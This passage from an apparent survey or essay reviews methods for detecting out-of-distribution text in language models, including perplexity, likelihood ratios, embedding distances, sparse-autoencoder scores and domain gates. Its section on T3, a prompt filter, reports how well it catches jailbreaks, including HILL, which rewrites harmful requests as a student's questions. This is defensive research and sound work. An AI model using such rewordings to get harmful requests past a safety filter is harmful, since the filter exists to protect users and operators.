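Someone who cannot search a model's training corpus may still have access to the model. Its probabilities and internal states both depend on the training text, so if either changes recognizably on unfamiliar inputs, a program could compute an OOD score without the corpus. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and some work very well in experiments. However, most need a sample of ID text for calibration, and the choice of sample determines which distribution the score refers to.

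### Sequence probability and length

A language model gives every text a probability, so the density definition (x is OOD if p_ID(x) < ε) looks easy to apply by replacing p_ID with the model's own probability and choosing a threshold.

The first obstacle is that longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.2, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁷ and a text of 100 tokens about 10⁻⁷⁰. A threshold between these values would flag the longer text as unfamiliar even if both came from the same web page.

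Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens of the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Both texts in the example have a perplexity of 5. But a perplexity threshold still treats the most predictable text as the most familiar, which can be badly wrong.

### Why the most probable text can be atypical

If a source emits the letter "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, independently each time, the most probable string of 100 letters is all "a"s. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Any particular string with ten "b"s has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The all-"a" string is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely.

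Even so, the source will almost never produce the all-"a" string. It is a single string, whereas about 17 trillion strings have ten "b"s, and together they account for 13% of the source's output. Strings with 4 to 16 "b"s account for 97%. Anyone who received 100 "a"s in a row would have good reason to suspect a different source, yet ranking by probability makes this string the most ID of all. Perplexity gives the same ranking, with 1.11 for the all-"a" string and 1.38 for a string with ten "b"s.

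Repetitive text is probably the closest equivalent in language. If a prompt repeats the word "transom" 1,700 times, a model can easily predict the rest after the first few repetitions, so the prompt would have very low perplexity even though hardly anyone writes such prompts.

The same problem occurs in real image data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the density it assigned to new CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher density. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the average log density was about 3,300 bits per image higher for the house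 numbers.

The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause this result. The researchers also found it with pictures of clothing as the training data and handwritten digits as the foreign data (2.958 against 1.833). It occurred in two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts tokens. A model trained on house numbers did not prefer CIFAR-10, so the effect does not run in both directions. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the means and variances of the two image sets and the curvature of the model's density. They advised against using such densities to detect OOD inputs until researchers understood this behaviour better.

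### The typical set

One repair is to flag inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe a test of this kind that Nalisnick and other researchers proposed in 2019. It uses the typical set, a concept from information theory. For N independent draws x₁ … x_N from a distribution p with entropy H, the typical set contains the sequences for which

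|H + (1/N) × Σ log p(x_n)| ≤ ε

The entropy H is the average value of −log p(x), so a sequence is typical if its average log-probability is close to the source's average. As N grows, the typical set comes to contain nearly all of the probability.

In the letter example, H is about 0.325 (using natural logarithms). Each "b" above or below ten moves the average by about 0.022. With ε = 0.14, the test accepts strings with 4 to 16 "b"s and rejects the all-"a" string, whose average is 0.22 away from H. The test would also flag most of the house numbers if their scores stay well below those of the training photographs.

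The test measures only one property of the string. Ninety "a"s followed by ten "b"s pass it perfectly, although ending with ten "b"s in a row is very unusual for this source. Li and colleagues make a similar objection using points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, where d is large. Nearly all such points lie about √d from the origin, so the origin looks highly atypical by distance. But the average of a point's coordinates is nearly always close to 0, so the origin looks perfectly typical by that measure. Someone therefore has to choose which property to test, based on which differences matter.

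A web corpus adds another difficulty because it mixes sources with different entropies. It contains software licences that a model can predict almost word for word and poems that it cannot predict. A range of perplexities wide enough to accept both would probably also accept much out-of-distribution text.

### Densities depend on the representation

The house-number result might look like a fault in the models, which better training could fix. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect model of the density, because a density depends on how one describes the data. If an invertible function f converts one description into another, the densities are related by

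p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |∂f/∂x|

where |∂f/∂x| measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the probability density of the side length x is 2x. The density is 1.8 for a cube with a side of 0.9 metres and 0.2 for one with a side of 0.1 metres, so the small cube looks nine times as unusual. If we describe the same cubes by their volume, x³, the density becomes 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x). This is about 0.74 for the large cube and 6.7 for the small one, so now the large cube looks nine times as unusual. Both descriptions contain the same information, and both densities are correct.

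Le Lan and Dinh go further and show that, under weak assumptions, the inputs can be described in a way that makes their density the same everywhere. Neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can then separate any input from any other. Another description can give each point any chosen density. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density-based detector relies on hidden assumptions about which description is right, and that its developer should state them.

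Judging some descriptions, such as the pixels of an image, to be more natural than others requires knowledge about images that the density doesn't contain. The objection that nobody uses such contrived descriptions therefore supports their conclusion.

The argument concerns continuous inputs, but text is discrete. Renaming the tokens does not change the probability of a sequence, because there is no continuous space to stretch. The proof therefore does not apply to the probability that a language model gives to a whole text.

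Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. A text with a probability of 10⁻¹² has a perplexity of 100 if it is split into 6 tokens and 10 if it is split into 12. A score can also depend on how finely the model distinguishes between inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model that learns the breeds will rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat. Similarly, a common request that people can phrase in a thousand ways may have a low probability in each wording.

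### Comparing a fine-tuned model with a pretrained one

Since one probability means little by itself, some detectors compare two. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, take a pretrained model and a copy that a developer has fine-tuned on some narrower kind of text, such as legal documents. Their score for a text x is

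S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than that of other texts, so the detector flags it as OOD. This method treats the fine-tuning data as the ID distribution and uses the pretrained model to represent all other text.

The idea comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. If ID inputs come from a known distribution p_in and OOD inputs from a known distribution p_out, the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) gives the best possible test between them. But p_out is usually unknown, so a developer has to choose a substitute. Zhang and colleagues point out that a threshold on plain probability also implicitly assumes a p_out, one in which every input is equally likely.

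The letter example shows how much the ratio depends on the substitute. If the alternative source emits "a" and "b" equally often, it gives all 100-letter strings the same probability. The ratio then ranks strings exactly as plain probability does, and the all-"a" string still looks the most ID. If the alternative source instead emits "a" 99% of the time, the all-"a" string is about 13,800 times likelier under it than under the original source, while a string with ten "b"s is about 1.9 million times likelier under the original. The ratio then correctly identifies the all-"a" string as OOD and the string with ten "b"s as ID.

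Using a pretrained model as the substitute assumes that OOD inputs are ordinary human language, rather than the random characters a uniform distribution would produce. The two models also share many tendencies, such as giving low probabilities to long texts and rare names, and these largely cancel in the ratio.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as the ID data. The OOD data were SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.008 for plain probability and 1.000 for the ratio.

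The detector had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Length probably explains most of this, because SST-2 consists of short sentences, which have higher probabilities than whole posts. When the OOD data were full-length IMDB reviews, the AUROC of plain probability rose to 0.755, even though the reviews were also about films.

The ratio's perfect score is less impressive than it looks beside the plain-probability score, because the two sets were very easy to separate. Reversing the plain-probability score would have given an AUROC of 0.992, and an earlier method based on distances between embeddings had already reached 1.000 on this test. Zhang and colleagues describe such cases as relatively easy for text.

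Short questions are harder to identify as unfamiliar because they contain few tokens to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model answer first, then scored the question and answer together. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. Such an answer can show that a question was unsuitable for the model even when the question alone does not. Scoring both together consistently improved detection for certain short questions.

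This ratio cannot show whether a text is OOD relative to the pretraining corpus, because it uses the pretrained model to represent OOD text. If the developer fine-tuned on legal documents, a newspaper article that occurs many times in the pretraining corpus may get a high OOD score. Testing whether a text is unfamiliar to the pretrained model itself would require a second model to represent text outside the corpus. When the corpus covers much of the web, it is hard to say what to train that second model on.

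### Distance between internal states

Other detectors ignore the probability of the text and look at the model's embeddings. The detector that Ren and colleagues used on summaries and translations starts by averaging a text's token embeddings into one vector. It then compares this vector with those of known ID texts, using the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the mean of the ID vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the distance of a vector z is

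MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where ID texts vary a lot. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A text that deviates by 3 in the first coordinate alone has a distance of 9, while one that deviates by 10 in the second alone has a distance of 1.

Ren and colleagues also used a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance. They fitted a second mean and covariance to a broad background collection, such as the web corpus C4, and subtracted the distance to this background from the distance to the ID texts. A positive result means the text fits the background better. The reasoning is the same as for the likelihood ratio, because the Mahalanobis distance is, up to constants, the negative log-density of a Gaussian distribution. They also trained a binary classifier to tell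 the embeddings of ID texts from those of background texts.

They compared these scores with the perplexity of the summaries generated by the summarization model that they had fine-tuned on BBC articles. The table shows AUROCs for four OOD sets. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom contain news from other publishers, the Reddit set contains informal stories, and SAMSum contains written dialogues.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
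|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Mahalanobis, summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Binary classifier, article | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN/Daily Mail, because the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of these articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. Stock sentences such as "All images are copyrighted" may have contributed, since a model can produce them with high confidence. Hofmann and colleagues later got almost the same result, with an AUROC of 0.417.

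The results in translation were more mixed. Ren and colleagues trained a model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition, and tested it on nine other sets of sentences. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.343 and 0.657. The relative Mahalanobis distance of the English sentences scored between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight sets but only 0.389 on the ninth, which contained legal texts. No other method did more than negligibly better than guessing on the legal texts.

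Legal texts had the highest single-word overlap with the training data of any test set (48.8%). The experimenters had labelled these texts OOD because of their origin, but they may have been quite typical of the training distribution. If so, the low AUROC is better evidence of a wrong label than of poor detectors.

Averaging the token embeddings also loses information. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each with a two-dimensional embedding. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so a distance based on averages cannot separate the two groups. Their method, AP-OOD, learns weights that emphasize the most informative tokens.

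On the summarization task, AP-OOD reduced the average FPR95 for articles to 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best previous method tested. In translation, it only reduced the best previous figure from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still accepted most of the OOD sentences. Short sentences probably give any such method little information to use.

The argument about representations applies to these distances, because embeddings are continuous. A non-linear transformation of the embeddings can change how inputs rank by Mahalanobis distance. Stretching an axis by a constant factor does not change the distance, since the covariance matrix changes with it. Each layer of a neural network applies a non-linear transformation, so a developer who measures distances at a different layer may get different answers about which inputs are unusual.

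A more practical limitation is that outsiders have no sample of an undisclosed pretraining corpus with which to calibrate the distance. Ren and colleagues computed μ and Σ from 10,000 texts in the summarizer's fine-tuning data. Outsiders can use other texts, but the distance then measures how unusual an input is compared with those texts.

### A score based on sparse autoencoders

*At the Edge of Understanding* uses a more detailed description of the model's internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each internal vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Some of these features correspond to ideas that a person can recognize. For an internal vector x, the autoencoder computes

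z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where z lists how strongly each feature is active, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the features, so most entries of z end up as zero.

The researchers expected an unfamiliar input to activate more features, or rarer ones, and to be harder to reconstruct. Their "energy score" adds the two signals:

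F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i × log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, one active on 1% adds about 4.6 times its strength, and one active on 0.1% adds about 6.9 times its strength.

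They first tested this on a model with 25 million parameters that they had trained only on the nearly typo-free TinyStories. They introduced typos into a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capital letters. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the number of active features in the sixth layer rose steadily by nearly 30%. The mean energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos.

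Changes in style also raised the score. Modern poems averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, which matches the intuition that Shakespeare's English is further from a modern children's story than modern poems are.

The energy score separated clean stories from stories with typos better than two older scores. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
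|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

All three scores are supposed to indicate how OOD a text is, but they were almost uncorrelated across individual texts when 20% of the words had typos (below 0.09 in absolute value for every pair). They were more strongly correlated under the larger shift, when 80% of the words had typos, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.66.

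The toy experiment is convincing because its OOD label comes from the known corpus and does not depend on the score. The model also works with single characters, so the typos did not change the number of tokens. This avoids a complication with larger models, whose tokenizers may split "hosue" into more pieces than "house".

### From typo-free stories to web-trained models

The researchers then added typos to MMLU exam questions and tested larger models on them. Typos in 5% of words reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and to 68.8% when 75% of words had typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5% at the 5% rate, even though it seemed to detect the typos in most of its reasoning traces. In Llama, the number of active features rose with the number of typos.

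*At the Edge of Understanding* describes these typos as OOD too, but the reason for that label in the toy model doesn't apply to Llama, because web corpora are full of typos. According to the paper's appendix, Llama's training data probably included many of them, which is why its energy scores for clean and misspelt stories overlap more than the toy model's do. Llama's mean energy score was 771.8 for clean stories and 858.9 for stories with typos in 80% of words.

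Some of the inputs may still have been OOD. People rarely misspell three words out of four, and a formal exam question with several typos may be uncommon even if typos in general are not. But the experiment did not measure how often such text appears in Llama's corpus. It is also much less plausible that the inputs were OOD at the 5% rate, where Llama had already lost over 15 points.

The loss of accuracy has other possible causes. A typo can remove information or make a word ambiguous, which would make the question harder for a human too. Memorization may also have played a part, since copies of MMLU questions circulate online and a typo could interfere with the recall of familiar wording. The researchers checked for this with MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid contamination. With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini lost 5.8 points on MMLU-CF, compared with 13.3 on the original. Llama lost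 7.4 points. Contamination therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but GPT-4o mini's smaller loss on MMLU-CF is consistent with contamination explaining a good part of it.

The rise in active features is also harder to interpret in Llama than in the toy model. Llama's tokens can span several characters, so typos can increase the number of tokens in a question. More tokens can activate more distinct features, even if every token is familiar.

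The company Goodfire trained the autoencoder for Llama on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, rather than on Llama's pretraining corpus. The values of s and p_i in the energy score come from this training data, so a high score means that Llama's internal state is unusual compared with its states during those conversations. Outsiders can compute the score because they can download the conversations. But a page of server logs could score as OOD because chatbot users seldom send such pages, even if Llama saw many of them in pretraining.

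The researchers offer some evidence that the score measures something useful. They divided misspelt stories into ten groups by energy score and fine-tuned the toy model on each group separately. Training on high-scoring stories reduced the final error on new misspelt stories by over 3% compared with training on the lowest-scoring group, apparently because the model could learn more from unusual stories. The gains were small with Llama, and the researchers suggest that it had already learned to deal with typos.

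Another experiment used naturally occurring errors from Spoken-SQuAD, a question-answering dataset whose passages were transcribed by speech recognition software and contain misheard and broken words. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to make its features on these passages more like its average features on the clean versions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcribed passages, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean ones, which were the ID data. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from practice with the task rather than from correcting an OOD state.

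An open-data model would allow a more direct test. One could count how often misspellings occur in its corpus, then compare the energy scores for common ones, such as "teh", with those for rare ones that distort a word equally. If the scores followed the counts, that would be good evidence that the energy score reflects familiarity. If they depended only on how badly the word was distorted, the energy score would be closer to a measure of difficulty.

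### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the basic problem, because most detectors measure something other than whether an input came from another distribution, which is what their users want to know. Scores based on feature distance measure how far the input's internal representation is from those of the training data, and scores based on uncertainty measure how unsure the model is about which label to choose. These scores often identify inputs from another distribution, but they don't have to.

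They find that classifiers can be unsure about ID images and confident about OOD ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show objects from several of its classes. Classifiers are unsure how to label these photographs, although they are plainly ID. Uncertainty-based detectors could barely separate them from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures are OOD for the same classifiers, which were as confident about them as about ID images.

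The critique of uncertainty applies to language models with little change. Many continuations of "My favourite colour is" are reasonable, so even a perfect model must be uncertain about what comes next in this ordinary text. More data would not remove that uncertainty, because it comes from the variety of things people write. The same model can be confident about the next word in a bizarre text, such as one word repeated 1,000 times.

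Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the right model, is one possible signal that an input is unfamiliar. Researchers often estimate it by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shrinks as the amount of in-distribution data grows. With unlimited data, it would vanish and no input would count as out-of-distribution, even though other distributions would still exist. In their test with an image classifier, a detector of this type got worse as they added training data. That test does not show whether the same happens with language models trained on trillions of tokens.

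Li and colleagues' only experiment with language used BART, a language model already fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD data were sentence pairs based on image captions (SNLI) and on Wikipedia questions (QNLI). Uncertainty-based detectors had an FPR95 of at least 95% on SNLI and, according to the detailed results, 83–88% on QNLI.

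This is weak evidence about generative models, since BART was choosing between three labels. It is also debatable whether a detector should have flagged SNLI, because its pairs pose the same task with the same labels and a user would normally want the model to answer them.

One objection to feature distance is weaker for generative models. A language model has to predict text about both dogs and cats, so it is more likely to represent the difference than the image classifier that could not tell them apart. But a second objection still applies. Only some of an embedding's hundreds or thousands of dimensions help to detect any particular kind of OOD input. Li and colleagues improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on images by over 10 points on average when they used the OOD data to select the useful dimensions. The dimensions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others,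 so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD input to expect.

The part of the critique about generative models applies most directly to language models, which are generative. Li and colleagues note that p(x) alone does not determine how likely x is to be OOD, because that also depends on how probable x is under the OOD distribution. In their example, ID inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, whose mean is an enormous negative number, treats larger numbers as more unusual. It achieves a higher AUROC, about 0.92, because the OOD inputs tend to be larger than the ID inputs.

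Improving a language model's fit to its corpus therefore doesn't necessarily make its probabilities better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) text. The likelihood ratio addresses this by comparing a text's probability under the model with its probability under a chosen alternative distribution. How well this works depends on how closely the alternative resembles the OOD inputs the model actually receives.

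Defenders of these scores can reply that a detector can be useful without implementing the definition of OOD. Hofmann and colleagues take a modest version of this position, saying that an OOD score should ideally rank inputs in the same order as the ID density but need not be a density itself. A stronger version would drop the ranking and require only that the score help with some decision, such as when to withhold an answer.

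Ren and colleagues' results on when a system should withhold its output support the stronger version. Perplexity was poor at detecting OOD inputs but a reasonable guide to quality on ID inputs. On inputs from other sources, combining perplexity with an embedding-based OOD score worked much better. Both scores can help decide when to withhold output without identifying where an input came from.

Under this defence, a developer has to show that the score predicts the model's errors on the kinds of input the model will receive. A high AUROC on a news summarizer does not establish that the same score will predict a chatbot's errors, so the developer should measure how often the model fails at different values of the score on those inputs. Success on that test would justify using the score as a warning, but not telling a user that nothing like their input was in the pretraining corpus. A detector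 that passes legal texts to a translation model has failed if its purpose is to recognize texts from another source, but has succeeded if its purpose is to predict errors and the model translates the texts well.

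## Can the term be defined without the pretraining corpus?

A company that builds a banking assistant on another developer's language model usually cannot search the model's pretraining corpus. It can instead collect examples of the requests the assistant should handle and call anything that departs from them OOD. It could also call an input OOD whenever a normally reliable model gets it wrong, regardless of where the input comes from. Neither definition needs the corpus, but the collected requests do not show what the model was trained on, and defining OOD by failure makes some common claims about OOD inputs true by definition.

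### Declaring a reference set

Dong and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to define OOD inputs for a language model in general. The corpora are so large that nobody can say precisely what they leave out, and defining OOD inputs is even harder because the model generates text. They think a definition is more feasible for a specific application, where OOD inputs are those that are irrelevant to the main task or deviate significantly from normal ones.

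A message can meet one of these criteria and not the other. If a customer of the bank reports a lost card in capital letters with a mistake in every word, the message is relevant but far from normal. A neatly written question about growing tomatoes is normal English but irrelevant. The company has to decide whether to flag irrelevant messages, abnormal ones, or both, which depends on what it will do with the messages it flags.

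The advantage of a declared reference set is that people can inspect it. If two employees disagree about whether a request is OOD, they can look at the examples and add any that are missing.

### Restricting a model to a domain

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses such a reference set to build a gate that checks whether a request falls within a system's intended domain. Its abstract expands "OOD" as "out-of-domain", while its introduction expands it as "out-of-distribution". The two terms are equivalent here because the reference distribution consists of in-scope requests.

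The method uses sparse autoencoders, as the energy score does, but it looks at how the active features change from one layer of the model to the next. For each text and layer, it averages every feature over the tokens, discards features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts, over the in-scope texts, how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next, and estimates

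p(j|i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where C(i, j) is the count for the pair, N(i) is the total of the counts for all pairs that begin with i, and D is the number of features, about 16,000. The constant α prevents pairs that never occurred from getting a probability of zero. A new text's score is the average of −log p(j|i) over all its pairs. For a banking assistant, a step from a feature for loans to one for interest rates should add little to the score, while a step from baking to oven temperatures should add a lot.

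The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma 2 models and compared it with the likelihood ratio, which also requires a copy of the model fine-tuned on in-scope text. The table shows AUROCs for the 2-billion-parameter version.

| In-scope texts | Out-of-scope texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | MNLI sentence pairs | 0.970 | 0.999 |
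| One section of AG News | The other three sections | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| SNIPS, five types of request | Two other types | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| CLINC150, 150 types of request | Requests of no listed type | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The likelihood ratio did better when the texts came from different collections, while feature transitions did better on AG News, where the texts are all news articles and differ only in subject.

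The result on CLINC150 was probably weak because the dataset's scope is broad. Its 150 types of request range from banking to mechanical instructions. The paper argues that the autoencoder's features are coarser than these types, so many different requests produce similar transitions. The 9-billion-parameter model did better, with an AUROC of 0.836. A general-purpose chatbot has a much broader scope still, so this kind of gate seems best suited to products with a narrow scope.

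Some of the errors on AG News are also debatable. With the Business section as the reference set, the Science and Technology articles that looked most in-scope were mostly about company finances, such as a report of rising profits at Intel. Among the Business articles wrongly flagged as out-of-scope, the most convincing cases were about things like messaging software. These classifications contradict the section labels but are defensible on content, so even a public reference set needs a rule for borderline cases.

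These AUROCs do not show that any of the articles were unlike Gemma's training data. Google has not published that data, but a large web corpus would normally contain plenty of news about both sport and business.

### Modelling acceptable prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, but the paper's system, T3, learns only from acceptable ones and flags whatever deviates from them. Its reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions for chatbots.

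T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three small embedding models and computes four numbers from each model's vectors. For the first two, it draws a ball around every reference prompt that just reaches that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. "Precision" is 1 if the new prompt lies inside any of these balls and 0 otherwise, while "density" depends on how many balls contain it. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference prompt. T3 fits a statistical model to these twelve numbers for safe prompts and flags new prompts whose numbers are unusual.

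Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that the system flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of harmful ones. These are their results for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples.

| Source of harmful text | AUROC | FPR95 (safe prompts flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
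| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| XSTest (questions worded much like safe ones) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The paper compares T3's 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline". However, its results also show that Perspective API, Google's toxicity filter, had lower rates than that baseline, at 51.7% on OffensEval and 10.7% on Davidson. T3 still did better on both, but compared with Perspective API, its reduction on Davidson is about threefold rather than seventeenfold.

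It is also unclear how much of T3's success comes from detecting harm. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from held-out parts of the instruction collections, so a system could score well on OffensEval by telling tweets from instructions. Testing T3 on harmless tweets would help to settle this. Its results in other languages have the same problem. T3 learned from English prompts and had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages, but that does not show that it would accept a harmless request in German.

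Some other results suggest that T3 has trouble when safe and harmful texts look alike. On pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which human raters had preferred one response to the other, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the reference set, because many of the preferred responses also contained profanity. A test with HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, suggests otherwise. T3 detected these questions with an AUROC of 0.98, although questions rewritten by the same method may share a recognizable style.

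The definitions of recall and coverage also make a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the test. Harmful prompts that closely resemble one another will have small balls containing few reference prompts, so they may look more unusual when tested together than they would in ordinary traffic.

T3 doesn't measure how unfamiliar a prompt is to the language model it protects. It screens prompts using only its own embedding models, so a prompt would get the same score whichever language model was behind the filter. Toxic text is common on the web, and a model trained on web pages has probably read a lot of it. The T3 paper nevertheless describes jailbreaks as OOD "by definition", on the grounds that they must deviate from natural language. HILL's questions are natural language, but T3 flagged them because they were unlike its sample of safe prompts, which is a much narrower distribution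 than natural language.

### What a reference set leaves out

Suppose a user sends a recipe to a system that summarizes news. The recipe is OOD relative to news articles, and the developer may well want to reject it. But the underlying model was probably trained on a huge number of recipes and might summarize this one well. Ganguly and colleagues report a similar case, with mathematical problems as the reference set and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the OOD inputs. Nearly all the methods they tried separated the two almost perfectly, but this does not mean that philosophy is OOD relative to the models' pretraining data.

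The opposite error is more dangerous. A question about a tax rule that changed last month is normal for an accounting assistant, so it is ID relative to the assistant's reference set, even though the model's training data cannot include the new rule. A gate that checks only the subject will let the question through, and the model may confidently apply the old rule.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists new laws, dialects, software interfaces and tools among the shifts that affect language models. It notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal, the interaction protocol or a hidden assumption changes. A reference set of prompts alone cannot represent all of these changes. For example, an identical request can become harder because the tool the model has to call now takes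 its arguments in a different order. The model itself can also make the reference set out of date, because people adapt what they ask to the answers they get.

### Defining OOD by failure

If the aim is to avoid errors, OOD inputs could be defined as those that the model gets wrong. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes recent research on classifiers that labels misclassified inputs as OOD and the rest as ID. This definition requires no corpus, so anyone who can check the answers can apply it to a closed model.

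Defining OOD inputs as those a model answers wrongly also makes the common claim that models fail on OOD inputs true by definition. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes large models as fundamentally bounded by their training data, so that domain shifts, rare cases and adversarial inputs can lead them to confident errors. As a claim about where inputs come from, this could turn out to be false. Suppose, however, that OOD means "answered wrongly", and that one model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly while a weaker one answers 600. The stronger model has 10 OOD inputs and the weaker one has 400, but both fail on all of their OOD inputs and none of their ID inputs, as would any other model, whatever its training data.

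The online discussion about the fnurzle contains an example of this reasoning. Another participant asked GPT-3.5 about a thought experiment in which shouting a racial slur is the only way to defuse a nuclear bomb in time, and the model advised against using the slur. The participant argued that since the model answers sensibly in most normal circumstances, this prompt can be classified as OOD. But moral dilemmas about bombs are common in books and on the web. The participant also suspected that post-training had caused the answer, in which case the model may have failed because the prompt was too similar to others where refusing to use a slur was correct.

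Defining OOD by failure also obscures the cases that matter most for judging generalization. Olmo 3 failed many ZebraLogic puzzles even though about half the test set was in its training data word for word, and a model handled the fnurzle question well even though the word was new. This definition would classify the failed puzzles as OOD and the fnurzle question as in-distribution.

Another problem is that a chatbot's output is partly random. It might answer the same question correctly seven times out of ten, which would make the question ID on some attempts and OOD on others. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests a way to limit such accidents. It calls OOD detection "often a misnomer", because it is generally unclear which distribution to check an input against, and argues that the label should depend on the whole training setup,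 including the data, the architecture and the optimizer. On this view, an input should not count as ID if only one model with one exact set of parameters meets the requirements. Applying this idea would mean training the model several times, which outsiders cannot do and which would be very expensive for the developer.

### A benchmark built from hard examples

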